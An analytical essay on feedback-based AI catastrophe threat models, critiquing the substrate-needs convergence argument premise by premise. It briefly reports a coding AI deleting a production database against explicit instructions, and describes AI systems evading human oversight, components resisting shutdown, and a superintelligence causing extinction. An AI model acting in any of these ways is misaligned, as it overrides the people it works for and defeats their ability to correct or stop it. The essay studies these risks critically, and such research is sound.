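# AI Threat Models Built on Runaway Feedback: How They Are Specified and Tested

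## Feedback, control and what a threat model must state

In AI safety, a threat model describes how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause severe harm through a particular mechanism, and what assumptions that mechanism needs. One family of threat models involves runaway feedback, in which AI systems change their surroundings, the changed surroundings alter the AI systems, and both move towards a harmful state faster than anyone can correct the process. Some of these models involve an AI system that plans against its makers, while others require only that many systems and institutions each respond to the conditions around them, without any plan.

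The phrase "convergent dynamics that cannot be controlled" comes from Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who study fundamental limits to control. In their central argument, substrate-needs convergence, they argue that selection would push self-sufficient AI towards creating the conditions its hardware needs, until humans could not survive. Arguments with the same structure appear in work on natural selection among AI agents, AI that designs its successors, models that learn from their own output, and the gradual loss of human influence over the economy and the state. A few include equations or an experiment, while others are only plausible stories. A little control theory makes the scope of each claim easier to see.

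### Loops and gain

In a feedback loop, a system changes its surroundings, and the changed surroundings then change the system. A familiar example is the howl of a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker, the amplifier sends it out again louder, and within a second the noise is unbearable. The same equipment works well when the microphone is moved back a few metres.

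The two positions differ in the loop gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies a deviation. The deviation grows if the gain's magnitude is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

Suppose the surroundings multiply some deviation, x, by 1.2 each round, while people remove a share c of it each round. Then

next x = 1.2 × (1 − c) × x

If a deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 each round and correction then removes 10% of it, the net gain is 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the deviation doubles in about 9 rounds. If correction removes 20%, the net gain is 0.96, and the deviation halves in about 17 rounds. The break-even point is one sixth, or about 16.7%. Correction is imperfect in both cases, but the deviation runs away only in the first. So neither the claim that people will correct problems as they arise nor the claim that correction will be imperfect settles whether a deviation will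 run away. A runaway model must give a reason to expect a net gain above 1, because that is its main premise.

Rounds also vary in length. Nine rounds might take nine years in a legislature and well under a second on an exchange. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one large sell order and the selling by high-frequency algorithms that followed it erased almost $1 trillion from US share prices. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, although the automated trading that made this possible had taken years to spread.

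### Control in four steps

Control, in the sense that matters here, is the ability of one system to keep another within a chosen set of states by detecting deviations and correcting them. Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, describes what this takes in practice, and his account reduces to four steps:

1. Detect what the other system is doing and what effects it has.
2. Model those effects, so as to predict where they lead.
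3. Compare the prediction with a reference, that is, with the states one wants.
4. Correct the difference by acting on the world.

A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off. Its only model is the built-in assumption that heating warms the room. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) divide the control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, with the model inside decision-making. They draw on the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's result that a good regulator needs a model of whatever it regulates. They add that the model has to cover future effects, because in a system with feedback a decision can reinforce the outcome it should prevent.

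Any of the four steps can fail, and some failures, such as delay, are less obvious than a broken sensor. If people can remove the whole of any deviation they see, they can eliminate it at once when their information is current. When their information is one round old, they subtract last round's value from this round's. The late, full-strength correction then causes instability itself. Starting from 1, and with the same factor of 1.2, the deviation runs 1.2, 0.24, −1.15, −1.67, −0.62, 1.26, 2.26, in swings that widen by nearly 10% a round.

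Correction can also fail because its capacity is limited. Suppose that each round, correction removes 20% of a deviation, which was enough before, but never more than 1 unit, and what remains then grows by 20%. A deviation of 5.9 units still shrinks, because 1.2 × (5.9 − 1) is 5.88, but a deviation of 6.1 grows to 6.12 and keeps growing. The corrector hasn't weakened, but it can't reverse a deviation above 6 units. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with a heating system too weak for a blizzard, and control theorists call the general principle Ashby's law of requisite variety.

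Someone can also control an outcome without controlling every part of the system. Chin and colleagues point out that a shepherd with a dog moves the flock where it should go without directing each sheep. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

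### Convergence, and what Ellen's definitions settle

A convergent dynamic is a process that moves toward the same kind of end state from many starting points. For example, a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom. A working thermostat is also a convergent dynamic, so the term does not by itself imply danger.

A gain above 1 also does not imply convergence. It means that a system is leaving its current state, but it does not determine where the system will end up. Bacteria in a flask multiply until the food runs out, and they reach about the same density whether the culture started with one cell or a thousand. A runaway threat model of Landry and Ellen's kind needs both growth away from the safe state and a harmful end state that the system reaches from nearly any starting point.

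Ellen's earlier definition concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include an irreducible possibility of self-modification. In this dynamic, the AGI's internals interact repeatedly with its connected surroundings, and these interactions converge on unsafe conditions. The space of interactions "falls outside even one theoretical limit of control". He later redefined the dynamic as an "AI convergent dynamic that cannot be sufficiently controlled", in which components that learn and adapt spread new effects through the environment. Some of the states these components explore are both unsafe and beyond at least one fundamental limit to control.

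The earlier wording requires only that the interactions escape control. The shepherd example shows why this might not be enough, since nobody controls every interaction within a flock. The later wording requires the unsafe states themselves to lie beyond a limit. This claim is stronger and harder to show, but it describes the situation that would threaten people.

Ellen counts AGI as safe if the conditions it brings about on Earth stay within the range humans need to survive. He calls this a minimum-threshold definition. It suits an impossibility argument, because if survival can't be guaranteed, no better outcome can be either. But it also counts a world as safe when people survive with no say over their own affairs, so a model of lost influence needs a different harmful region.

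The meaning of "long term" matters at least as much to the argument. Ellen means perpetuity in theory and over a thousand years in practice. If a safeguard has a constant 0.1% chance of irrecoverable failure each year, the risk is about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand, and failure is certain in perpetuity. Someone could therefore accept Ellen's conclusion on his horizon and still think the danger this century is small. If someone else replied, fairly, that extinction in year 900 is still extinction, much of their dispute would be about the horizon and little of it about AI.

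### Where the loop runs

It helps to sort the threat models by what the feedback loop passes through, because that determines what anyone could measure and who would have to correct the loop.

- The system's own planning. An AI system acts, sees the result and acts again. If extra resources or weaker restraints make its next action more effective, it has a reason to seek more of them, whatever its goal; this is the claim of instrumental convergence.
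- Selection among copies. Variants that leave more copies become more common, and by their numbers they alter the conditions that the next variants face. No system has to intend this.
- Data. A model's output enters the material from which later models learn, or its predictions change the behaviour that it predicts.
- An organisation's oversight. Staff hand work to AI, then hand over some of the checking as well, and lose practice at both. The next error gets through more easily.
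- Social institutions. Firms and governments come to depend less on people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. People lose leverage, and with it the means to slow the next round of replacement.

A single series of events could involve several of these loops. In the same quarter, a company might deploy agents that plan, retrain them on their own logs and let its reviewers' skills decline. Distinguishing the loops is still useful because fixing one may not affect the others. Perfectly obedient agents, for example, would eliminate the planning loop but not the institutional one.

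Chin classifies catastrophic risks partly by whether their causal path is linear or contains feedback and cascades. Gradual loss of control is classified as non-linear and involving many agents, while sudden loss of control is classified as linear and involving one. The linear label is odd, because Chin describes the sudden case as a rapid rise to superintelligence through "fast takeoff" or recursive self-improvement, and an AI that improves its own ability to improve itself is a clear example of a feedback loop. The linear part of the path begins only after that loop has produced a superintelligence.

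### How much control people lose, and how

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop AI systems. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, includes only cases with "no clear path to regaining control".

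Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to bring order to this by rating scenarios on two scales. Severity covers how many people an event affects and how badly; persistence covers how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is easy to contain. Their examples include a coding system that wiped a production database against explicit instructions.
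- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. A review of 130 works yielded 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the damage. Eight of those were classified as bounded and four as strict.

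The categories are more convincing than the graph behind them. Stix and colleagues lacked separate data for severity and persistence, so they used the same economic estimate for both. As a result, no scenario on their graph can be severe and brief, as the Flash Crash was. They also left human disempowerment out of their review because they considered it too uncertain. The review therefore largely omits loops through social institutions, which are among the slowest and hardest to reverse.

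They observe that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost. This applies to every model of this kind. For example, at a gain of 1.08 per round, a deviation of 1 grows to about 2 after nine rounds, 10 after thirty and 100 after sixty. If harm begins at 100, people lost control at the start, when correction fell short of the break-even point, but for most of the sixty rounds they would have seen little sign of it.

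How people lose control is a separate matter from how much they lose. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the distinction between active and passive loss from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In active loss, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. In passive loss, people hand important decisions to AI because competitors do so or because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. Active loss can be slow, since an AI system could undermine oversight for years. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies methods from safety engineering, lists speed separately, contrasting a quick, overt takeover with vulnerabilities that build up to a trigger point.

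For passive loss, there is already some evidence about individual steps of the control loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment, relevant to the fourth step, in which 2,784 participants checked annotations suggested by AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. For the first step, the report cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Neither study demonstrates a feedback loop, which would require evidence that weaker skill or less careful checking leads to more reliance on AI, and that this reliance weakens skill or checking further. The report calls effects on whole institutions "highly speculative".

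### What a testable model must state

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, compares threat modelling to NASA's study of how a mission could fail. The aim is to find failures plausible enough to be worth working on, not to prove them inevitable. A model may also be conditional. Bales assumes, for instance, that no single actor dominates the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow. He splits his model into three claims, so a critic can accept the first and reject the second. The claims are that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these harms will make each other much worse, and that the total will amount to a catastrophe.

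Researchers at DeepMind asked for something similar in 2022. Their *Threat Model Literature Review* covered accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe. For some of these accounts, they separated a development model (how the dangerous system comes to exist) from a risk model (how the system then does harm). They complained that one influential account had no development model, and that another described a cascade of failures that was hard to judge because it did not specify which systems society would have automated. They praised a third for being very clear about its assumptions.

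Models built on feedback need a few further things. A testable one states:

- the system and its boundary, including who is supposed to be in control of what, since a company can keep control of its agents while the public loses control of the company;
- the loop, with a step that leads back to the beginning;
- the assumed gain, or at least a reason to put it above 1 after correction;
- the limit that defeats correction, such as delay, capacity or missing information;
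- the harmful region;
- the timescale;
- a refuting observation, meaning a result that would show one of the assumptions to be false.

A model of an event that has not happened can still satisfy the last item, because the observation only has to refute a premise, not the catastrophe itself. Premises about gain or delay can often be tested by measurement long before any disaster.

Chin's pathway diagrams give a careful account of loss of control but don't meet this list. Each runs from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to a consequence. For sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, the event is that it creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. For gradual loss, AI with general capabilities displaces human labour, and humans lose autonomy. The table sets the gradual pathway beside a made-up model of the tumour clinic,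 which is included only to show what an answer to each item looks like.

| Item | Skill loss in a clinic (illustration) | Chin's gradual pathway |
|---|---|---|
| System and boundary | One clinic's doctors and their AI tool | General-purpose AI and the economy, with no sharp boundary |
| Loop | Use of the tool erodes unaided skill; weaker skill increases use | Wide use of AI displaces workers, who then cannot afford basic needs; no return step |
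| Gain | Extra reliance for each point of lost skill, not yet measured | Not given |
| Limit on correction | Too few doctors left who can check the tool unaided | Hard to act early, because people want the capability |
| Harmful region | More missed tumours than before the tool arrived | Loss of autonomy |
| Timescale | Months to a few years | Gradual, with no duration |
| Refuting observation | Unaided skill levels off while use of the tool continues | Not given |

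Chin wanted the pathways to show where people could intervene, and they do. For example, they show that gradual loss calls for measures downstream, in how society absorbs AI. Chin acknowledges that each diagram covers a single scenario and assigns no probabilities or severities. But for a runaway model, the serious omission is the return step. Without it, displacement might stop at some new level and stay there, as it has after earlier waves of automation, and the diagram does not distinguish that outcome from a collapse.

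## Substrate-needs convergence, premise by premise

Substrate-needs convergence includes the return step that Chin's gradual pathway lacks. The parts of an AI system alter their surroundings, and the altered surroundings then affect which parts the system builds, repairs and copies. Landry and Ellen think that over centuries this loop would lead to human extinction, even if the AI began with goals its makers would endorse. They make their case across many essays and interviews. Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen helped edit, gives a more compact version.

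### The nine steps

Petillo writes about artificial superintelligence, by which he means an AI able to maintain itself and shape world events. In paraphrase, his chain runs:

1. No system can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and influence its wider environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee.
3. Among those effects are new subsystems that promote growth more than the AI intended.
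4. Selection favours such subsystems over the ones that serve the AI's original goals.
5. Holding off this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Subsystems that best meet their own needs therefore replace the others, little by little.
7. Silicon-based machines and carbon-based life need physical conditions that can't coexist.
8. Self-sustaining machines outcompete living things.
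9. The AI therefore expands until it has destroyed all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

Steps 6 and 9 are inferences. Step 6, that growth-promoting parts take over, follows if such parts appear, selection favours them and nothing can hold them back. Step 2 is partly an inference too, since it applies the general limit in step 1 to machinery that changes itself. The other six steps are premises.

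Two of the steps don't strictly follow from the ones before them. Petillo words step 6 so that only the *maximally* efficient parts win, but steps 3 to 5 support at most the replacement of worse growers by better ones. Step 9 also needs an unlisted premise: that expansion doesn't stop while the Earth is still habitable.

Ellen and several of his critics agree that step 5 is the main crux. The other premises have problems that would remain even if step 5 were true.

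### Parts that make parts

Petillo pictures AI as a population of components with fluid boundaries, whereas most discussions of superintelligence are about a single agent with a goal. He assumes nothing about whether there is one AI or many, or how fast AI takes off. He pictures a population because hardware wears out. An AI that outlasts its makers has to produce its own replacement parts, which requires mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines. Its machinery is then a changing collection of parts, some newly built and some running newly learned code, and selection can act on any differences between them that carry over to later parts.

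In a hypothetical fully automated supply chain, a software update makes one type of controller order slightly more spares of its own type than the plant needs. The plant still meets its targets, so no alarm goes off. A year later, more of the plant's controllers run the updated software, and they order more spares too.

This is why the argument covers only self-sufficient systems. *Limits to Control*, a page that Ellen edited in 2025 to define the research field, describes fully autonomous AI as an assembly of artificial components that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself there without humans or other organic life. No present system comes close. As long as people make and install the parts, they decide what the system copies and pay for any surplus controllers. Ellen does extend the idea to companies, since a corporation that had automated its whole chain of production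 and maintenance would count as general AI by his definition.

The argument depends on what an AI is made of as well as on its independence. In the discussion of his summary, Petillo asked about bioengineered creatures that did the work of advanced AI. Ellen answered that substrate-needs convergence would apply to them little or not at all, though he would still worry about them for other reasons.

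There are early signs of AI working on its own substrate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that AI methods already help place components on chips, generate circuit code and repair hardware designs. These are all design tasks, which are very different from running the mines that supply the metals for chips. The number of supply-chain steps that still need human labor would be a better measure of self-sufficiency.

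### Selection from outside

Instrumental convergence comes from optimisation inside an AI system, for goals that the system represents. For instance, an AI planning to improve its predictions may acquire more computers. In *The Control Problem* (2023) and the discussion beneath it, Ellen contrasts such explicit planning with the effects that physical components have on the world whether or not any part of the system tracks them. Substrate-needs convergence comes from selection acting on the system from outside, for needs that the system may not represent at all.

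Ellen objects even to calling these needs an incentive. He points out that small dinosaurs had no motive to turn the hair-like projections on their front legs into feathers. Similarly, no program in the supply-chain example has a motive to add controllers.

The distinction affects what would count as a safeguard and how anyone could detect the problem. Good goals would remove much of the danger from an AI's planning, but they wouldn't by themselves stop the controllers from multiplying. An inspector who reads the AI's plans might find nothing wrong, and would have to track the components over several generations to see which features were associated with more copies.

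In the discussion of Petillo's summary, one reader accepted the whole chain of reasoning for the sake of argument and asked why a well-meaning superintelligence wouldn't reach the same conclusion and shut itself down. Another participant answered that it depends on timing. An AI still inside a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators that building it was a mistake. Once its parts have spread across the world, a shutdown would select for the parts that are hardest to switch off, since those would be the ones left running.

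### Under 500 years

By Landry's estimate, as Ellen reports it, selection among the components of self-sufficient machinery would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across whole ecosystems. Carbon-based life needed about 3.7 billion years to produce a species capable of starting a mass extinction. Ellen gives four reasons for the difference:

- Machines would begin with working parts. They could repurpose existing software and infrastructure, while the first cells had to evolve everything.
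- Standard hardware lets code spread by copying, with very little matter to move.
- Factories make hardware components in days to months, and people take decades to raise another person.
- The Earth is much further from the conditions that machines need than from those that living things need, so machines would change it more.

The first three are fair reasons to expect machine evolution to outpace biological evolution. The fourth seems to be a reason to expect the opposite, since a larger change takes longer at any given rate.

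None of the four yields a number, and no published calculation seems to connect them to 500 years. A rough calculation shows how much the timing depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose that one component in a million has a feature that gives it 1% more copies per generation than the rest. Components with that feature make up half the population after about 1,390 generations. That takes about 115 years if a generation lasts a month, and nearly 7,000 if it lasts five years, as it might for a server. With a 10% advantage, the times fall to 12 and 725 years. So 500 years is possible, but so are much shorter and much longer times. These estimates cover only the spread of the feature through the machinery, which then still has to make a planet uninhabitable.

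Landry's own time estimates vary. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, a rough record of a 2023 interview, he mentions about a hundred years, hundreds of years, and very high probabilities within a thousand years. The extrapolation he offers there is about energy use. He argues that if it kept growing as it has over the past thousand years, waste heat alone would make the Earth's surface hotter than the Sun's in well under 400 years.

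The 400-year figure looks too low by a factor of three or more. The host, Jim Rutt, estimated that more people, each using more energy, had multiplied the burden on the environment about 130 times since 1700, which is growth of 1.5% a year. Starting from today's consumption of roughly 20 terawatts, growth at that rate would take about 1,400 years to bring the surface to the Sun's temperature. Reaching it in 400 years would take growth of 5.3% a year. Even at 1.5%, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in under 700 years. But the calculation describes energy use by people and has no term for selection among machines.

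### Limits, variation and growth

Hardly anyone disputes that control is incomplete, but this doesn't support a conclusion as strong as Landry's. In the Jim Rutt Show interview, he relies partly on Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. He infers that, in the general case, nobody could establish that an AI will be even 10% aligned for ten minutes. Rutt replied that engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will survive every earthquake either, so they reduce the risk until it is acceptable. Landry answered that engineers have models of bridges that come close to the truth, but that such modelling breaks down for an AI whose outputs return as inputs.

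His point about feedback is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem. The theorem is about arbitrary programs, and engineers can choose to build only programs they can check. It is an open question whether a useful, self-sufficient AI could be one of those programs.

For step 2, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives a hypothetical case. An AI repairs a circuit design, and the repaired version passes its simulation tests even though the repair has weakened a rule about who may access what. Every later design that reuses the module inherits the flaw. The change is both unforeseen and heritable, as the argument requires. But step 3 also needs some changes that make something grow, and this one doesn't.

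Petillo compares such changes to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but a few resist and can kill the body. He leaves open whether an AI would do better than an immune system because it is intelligent, or worse because it is larger and more complex. He adds that a tumour weakens its host, whereas growth-promoting components might make the whole system more robust. The surplus controllers could be useful spares, which would give the AI less reason to remove them.

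Step 4 is uncontroversial, as Petillo says, as long as nothing interferes. But a component's fitness depends on its surroundings, which include whatever inspects and scraps components. If an inspector destroys every controller that over-orders, controllers that order the right number leave more copies. One of Ellen's critics in the discussion of *The Control Problem* supposed that most domesticated species would turn feral within a few generations of returning to the wild. If so, selection favoured tameness only while people did the selecting. Selection therefore favours growth over the AI's goals only if the inspectors fail to keep up, which is what step 5 asserts, so step 4 depends on step 5.

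### Different needs and conflicting needs

Machines and bodies need different conditions. Landry notes in the Jim Rutt Show interview that the materials in machines form at temperatures above 500 °C, and often around 1,500 °C, while computers run best in the cold and dry. Ellen adds low oxygen and toxic chemicals to the list. But different needs don't always conflict. People can live near a chip factory because it keeps its furnaces and toxic chemicals indoors. Needs conflict only when meeting one set prevents meeting the other, whether by using up the same land, water or energy or by spoiling a shared environment.

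Ellen also says that hardware tolerates a wider range of temperatures and pressures than the human body. If so, machines could run in a climate that suits people. He accepts that machines could control temperature and pressure locally, but he says the danger comes from countless subtler conditions that would escape control. He doesn't name these conditions, so there is little to measure.

The idea that selection would push machines to remake the planet to suit themselves has another difficulty. Suppose air with little oxygen slows corrosion. A machine can get such air by sealing its case, which takes little effort and benefits only that machine. A machine that tried to strip oxygen from the atmosphere would do all the work while every rival shared the benefit, so selection among machines would favour the sealed case.

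Pollution is different because the polluter saves money while others bear the damage. If machines tolerate that damage better than people do, selection among machines won't stop it. Landry and Ellen would have a stronger case if they based it on waste.

One of Ellen's critics raised a biological precedent in the discussion of *The Control Problem*. Aerobic life probably wiped out most of the anaerobic ecosystem before it, through the oxygen that photosynthesis released as waste. Anaerobic microbes still survive in mud and animal guts, so they didn't go entirely extinct, although people couldn't retreat to such refuges. The critic also thought machines and living things could conceivably form a symbiosis, since evolution has produced symbiosis before. Ellen replied that the earlier partnerships were between organic life forms, and that an AI able to maintain itself wouldn't need what people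 could offer. He is right that past symbiosis guarantees nothing, but the critic only had to show that step 7 doesn't have to hold.

Step 8, the competitive advantage of machines, needs more scrutiny than it has received. Ellen argues that motors outdo muscles, that code copies itself faster than people can learn, and that factories can make components faster than families can raise workers. He grants that brains use less energy than chips and that machine life takes more to get started. Most of these points concern the ability to do jobs, but the argument requires an advantage in self-maintenance, where living things do very well. A bacterium copies itself within hours from common elements at room temperature, while by Landry's own account a modern chip foundry depends on resources and coordination across six continents.

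### Where expansion stops

Faster growth doesn't imply endless growth. In the simplest ecological model of a population with limited resources, the growth rate is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the size of the population, r is how fast it grows when small, and K is the size at which it stops. Variants with a higher r get to the ceiling sooner. Whether people survive depends on K, the amount of machinery the Earth would carry in the end, and none of the nine steps fixes it.

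Petillo considers one reason why the ceiling might be low enough. Machines might gain less and less from taking over the last pockets of living nature, while the benefit of leaving some life around stayed constant. He dismisses this objection as grasping at straws. He argues that because selection acts on every part of the AI all the time, the sceptic must explain why any part of the biosphere would stay off limits. This seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since the argument concludes that *all* biological life dies, and populations in nature routinely stop growing before they have filled every space.

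Rutt's objection in the interview was about scale. He guessed that the world's chip factories would fit into 100 square miles and its data centres into 1,000, and he pointed out that farming has done far more damage than either. A thousand square miles is about 0.002% of the Earth's land. For data centres to cover a tenth of the land, their area would have to double between 12 and 13 times. That would take about 125 years if it doubled every decade and about 500 if it doubled every forty years, so Rutt's figures are reassuring only if we expect the doubling to end.

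Rutt does expect that, because exponential growth stops when something runs out. He would rather people stopped the growth earlier by capping energy use per person. Landry replied that a foundry's toxic effects spread far beyond its site, and that technology would create its own demand once people had dropped out of production.

Machines could also go elsewhere in the solar system, as the critic in the discussion of *The Control Problem* pointed out. Ellen answered that an invasive species in Australia can't collectively decide to move to another island. She argued that some machines might leave, but those that didn't spend resources on leaving would stay and multiply. This is a good answer to the idea that all the machines would leave Earth, but it doesn't show how far the remaining ones would spread.

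The critic then offered India's cows as an example of lasting self-restraint, since the Hindu majority has never accepted beef. Another reader gave an economic explanation: a family with too little land to graze a cow can still own one, because it wanders and feeds on other people's land. If so, the restraint lasted because it was profitable, which supports Ellen's argument more than the critic's. Ellen dismissed the comparison, saying his argument concerns self-sufficient machinery, not human societies.

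### The human brake

If incomplete control and pressure to grow lead to ruin, the same reasoning seems to apply to humans. They can't foresee everything they cause, their economies reward growth, and they had altered the planet long before AI. Yet industry has not destroyed the natural world, and it may never do so. Petillo accepts this and attributes it to people's dependence on the living world for survival. A society that ruins its soil goes hungry, and the memory of such local collapses pushes people towards cooperation and restraint. An AI on a different substrate has no such built-in reason to protect the biosphere.

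The reply does explain why the two cases might differ, but the human brake is weak. Rutt's 130-fold increase happened despite it, and people have wiped out many species that they could live without. Machines would also have a brake once heat, dust or corrosion began to damage them, but people might be dead by then.

Petillo's reply also makes self-sufficiency relevant again. As long as machines need people to run mines and foundries, anything that harms people also harms the machines' supply of parts. Landry expects this dependence to fade as automation removes people first from physical work and then from intellectual work. The constraint on harming people would therefore weaken gradually, and economists could track it by measuring the share of essential production that still relies on human labour.

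### What would confirm or refute each premise

The table leaves out steps 6 and 9, which are inferences from the other steps and may not be valid, and adds the unlisted premise about expansion.

| Premise | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Observable before self-sufficient AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Control is incomplete | Well-monitored systems still surprise their operators | Operators of a complex, open system predict every relevant effect | Yes |
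| 2. Self-modification has unforeseeable effects | AI-made changes pass every test and later cause new kinds of fault | Long runs of self-modification bring no surprises | Yes, in software and chip design |
| 3. Some of these effects promote growth | Components spread beyond their purpose, though nobody designed them to | Many varied generations show no such spread | Partly, in simulations and closed test plants |
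| 4. Selection favours growth over the original goals | Fast-copying variants gain ground despite inspection | Restrained variants hold their ground under inspection | Partly; the result depends on the inspection |
| 5. The control needed exceeds the control possible | A checked proof, or failures that mount however much control people add | Failures stay rare as systems grow and change | Only on a small scale |
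| 7. Physical needs conflict | Containing the harm always costs machine industry more than it can bear | Automated factories run for decades without fouling their surroundings | Largely, at existing factories |
| 8. Machines outcompete life | Automated industry maintains itself with less land and energy than living rivals need | Upkeep goes on requiring people | Partly; the full test requires self-sufficiency |
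| Unlisted: expansion doesn't stop in time | Machine industry keeps growing after human demand levels off | It levels off with habitable land to spare | No |

Since the conclusion needs every premise, refuting any one of them would be enough to defeat the argument. Step 7 may be the easiest to investigate, because engineers can measure what factories release today and estimate the cost of containing it. Such measurements couldn't rule out a conflict at a much larger scale, but they would provide a list of specific conditions in place of "innumerable" ones.

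### Plausible or provable

Petillo argues only that the outcome is plausible. He writes that showing it to be likely or certain would take very different support, and he notes that some researchers consider the argument provably true. Ellen, one of the more confident, describes human extinction as a necessary result of self-sufficient AI.

When a reader of Petillo's summary asked for a link to the proof of step 5, Ellen didn't supply one. He asked whether the reader would recognise a proof in an unfamiliar analytical language, and compared the situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. He thought it was pointless to discuss the formal version until people understood the shape of the argument, which would require them to spend at least a fifth as much time as he spent explaining it. Difficult proofs take time to check, but mathematicians could check Gödel's because he had published it.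 Until Landry and Ellen publish theirs, their claim to have a proof gives outsiders little reason to believe the conclusion.

They have published only prose arguments, and *The Control Problem* omits the formal reasoning for brevity. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has written papers on impossibility results and on whether people can control AI that bear on steps 1 and 5. Even a complete proof that AI is uncontrollable would leave the later steps unproven, because uncontrollable AI need not converge on extinction. *Limits to Control* lists impossibility theorems among the things the field aims to discover and verify. Any such theorem would be conditional, because steps 7 and 8 are claims about chemistry and industry that logic alone can't settle.

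The critic who brought up the solar system reached a similar verdict in the discussion of *The Control Problem*. He called the argument a plausible scenario but thought that claiming logical inevitability weakened it. He thought the argument showed, at best, that the problem was unsolvable in practice. Ellen replied that this would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He may be right about policy, since someone who finds the outcome merely plausible could support the same restrictions.

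Researchers planned a workshop in 2025 to make the subject more formal. According to the announcement, *Limits to Control Workshop* (2025), it was to run from 11 to 13 June at the University of Louisville in Kentucky. The philosopher Anders Sandberg planned to ask whether theoretical limits to control "actually tell us anything", and Thibaud Veron planned to present toy models of control dynamics. The reading list included two forthcoming papers, one by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Veron on control limits and one by Richard Everheart on a logical framework. Neither seems to be out as of October 2026, though either could have appeared under another title. *Limits to Control* lists three later essays by Petillo and Ellen, dated between 27 June and 7 August 2025.

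## Whether error correction can hold off selection

Premise 5 compares the control an AI would need to stop fast-growing parts from displacing the ones that serve its goals with the most control any system could have. Petillo claims that the first is strictly greater than the second. When Landry and Sandberg debated the argument, they arrived at much the same question of how well error correction can work.

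Petillo has since explained why he expects the needed control to be so large. Sceptics tend to think of engineering, where failures are rare and seldom build on each other. Aircraft engineers prevent crashes, but they put far less effort into steering the effects of jet travel on society, and some of those effects, including military demand, probably changed what engineers built next. Petillo thinks the errors that feed selection are mostly side effects like these, which get little attention. He may be right, but that doesn't show that the control needed exceeds the control possible. That premise still needs support from general results about control and computation.

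### Requisite variety

Ashby's law concerns the number of different responses a controller has. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) illustrates it with a factory robot that fits four types of screw. The robot must tell four situations apart and act differently in each, and two new types of screw raise the number to six. The law also limits how well a controller with too few responses can do. If 12 disturbances are possible and each would lead to a different outcome under any one response, a controller with four responses can narrow the outcomes to three at best.

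Gershenson's traffic lights illustrate the law. They adjust to passing cars and perform close to the theoretical optimum at all traffic densities. They perform worst at densities where the traffic is more complex than the lights.

Under the law, only differences that call for different responses matter. A thermostat has two responses, while the air in a room has far too many molecular arrangements to list. The thermostat works because almost all arrangements at the same temperature need the same response. So the law supports premise 5 only if harmful variants need many different responses. If scrapping a component always works, one response is enough, and the difficulty is knowing which component to scrap.

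Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites the law as part of his case that people can't fully control advanced AI. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks for complete certainty. One of his proofs uses the order "Disobey!", which an AI can neither follow nor refuse without disobeying. This shows that no AI can obey every conceivable order, but people lose nothing by never giving that one. He grants that a program for noughts and crosses can be fully verified and that safer AI is possible, but he thinks partial safety isn't good enough when extinction is at stake. That is a view about acceptable risk, whereas premise 5 is that the shortfall in control is large enough for selection to overcome error correction.

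### One bit for one bit

Knowing what to scrap takes information, and there is a theorem about how much control information can buy. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure uncertainty about a system's state as entropy, in bits. They compare a controller that acts blindly (open-loop) with one that looks first (closed-loop), and prove that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

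Here ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, and I(X;C) is the information that the controller C has about the state X. Each bit of this information therefore lets the controller remove at most one more bit of entropy than it could without observing X.

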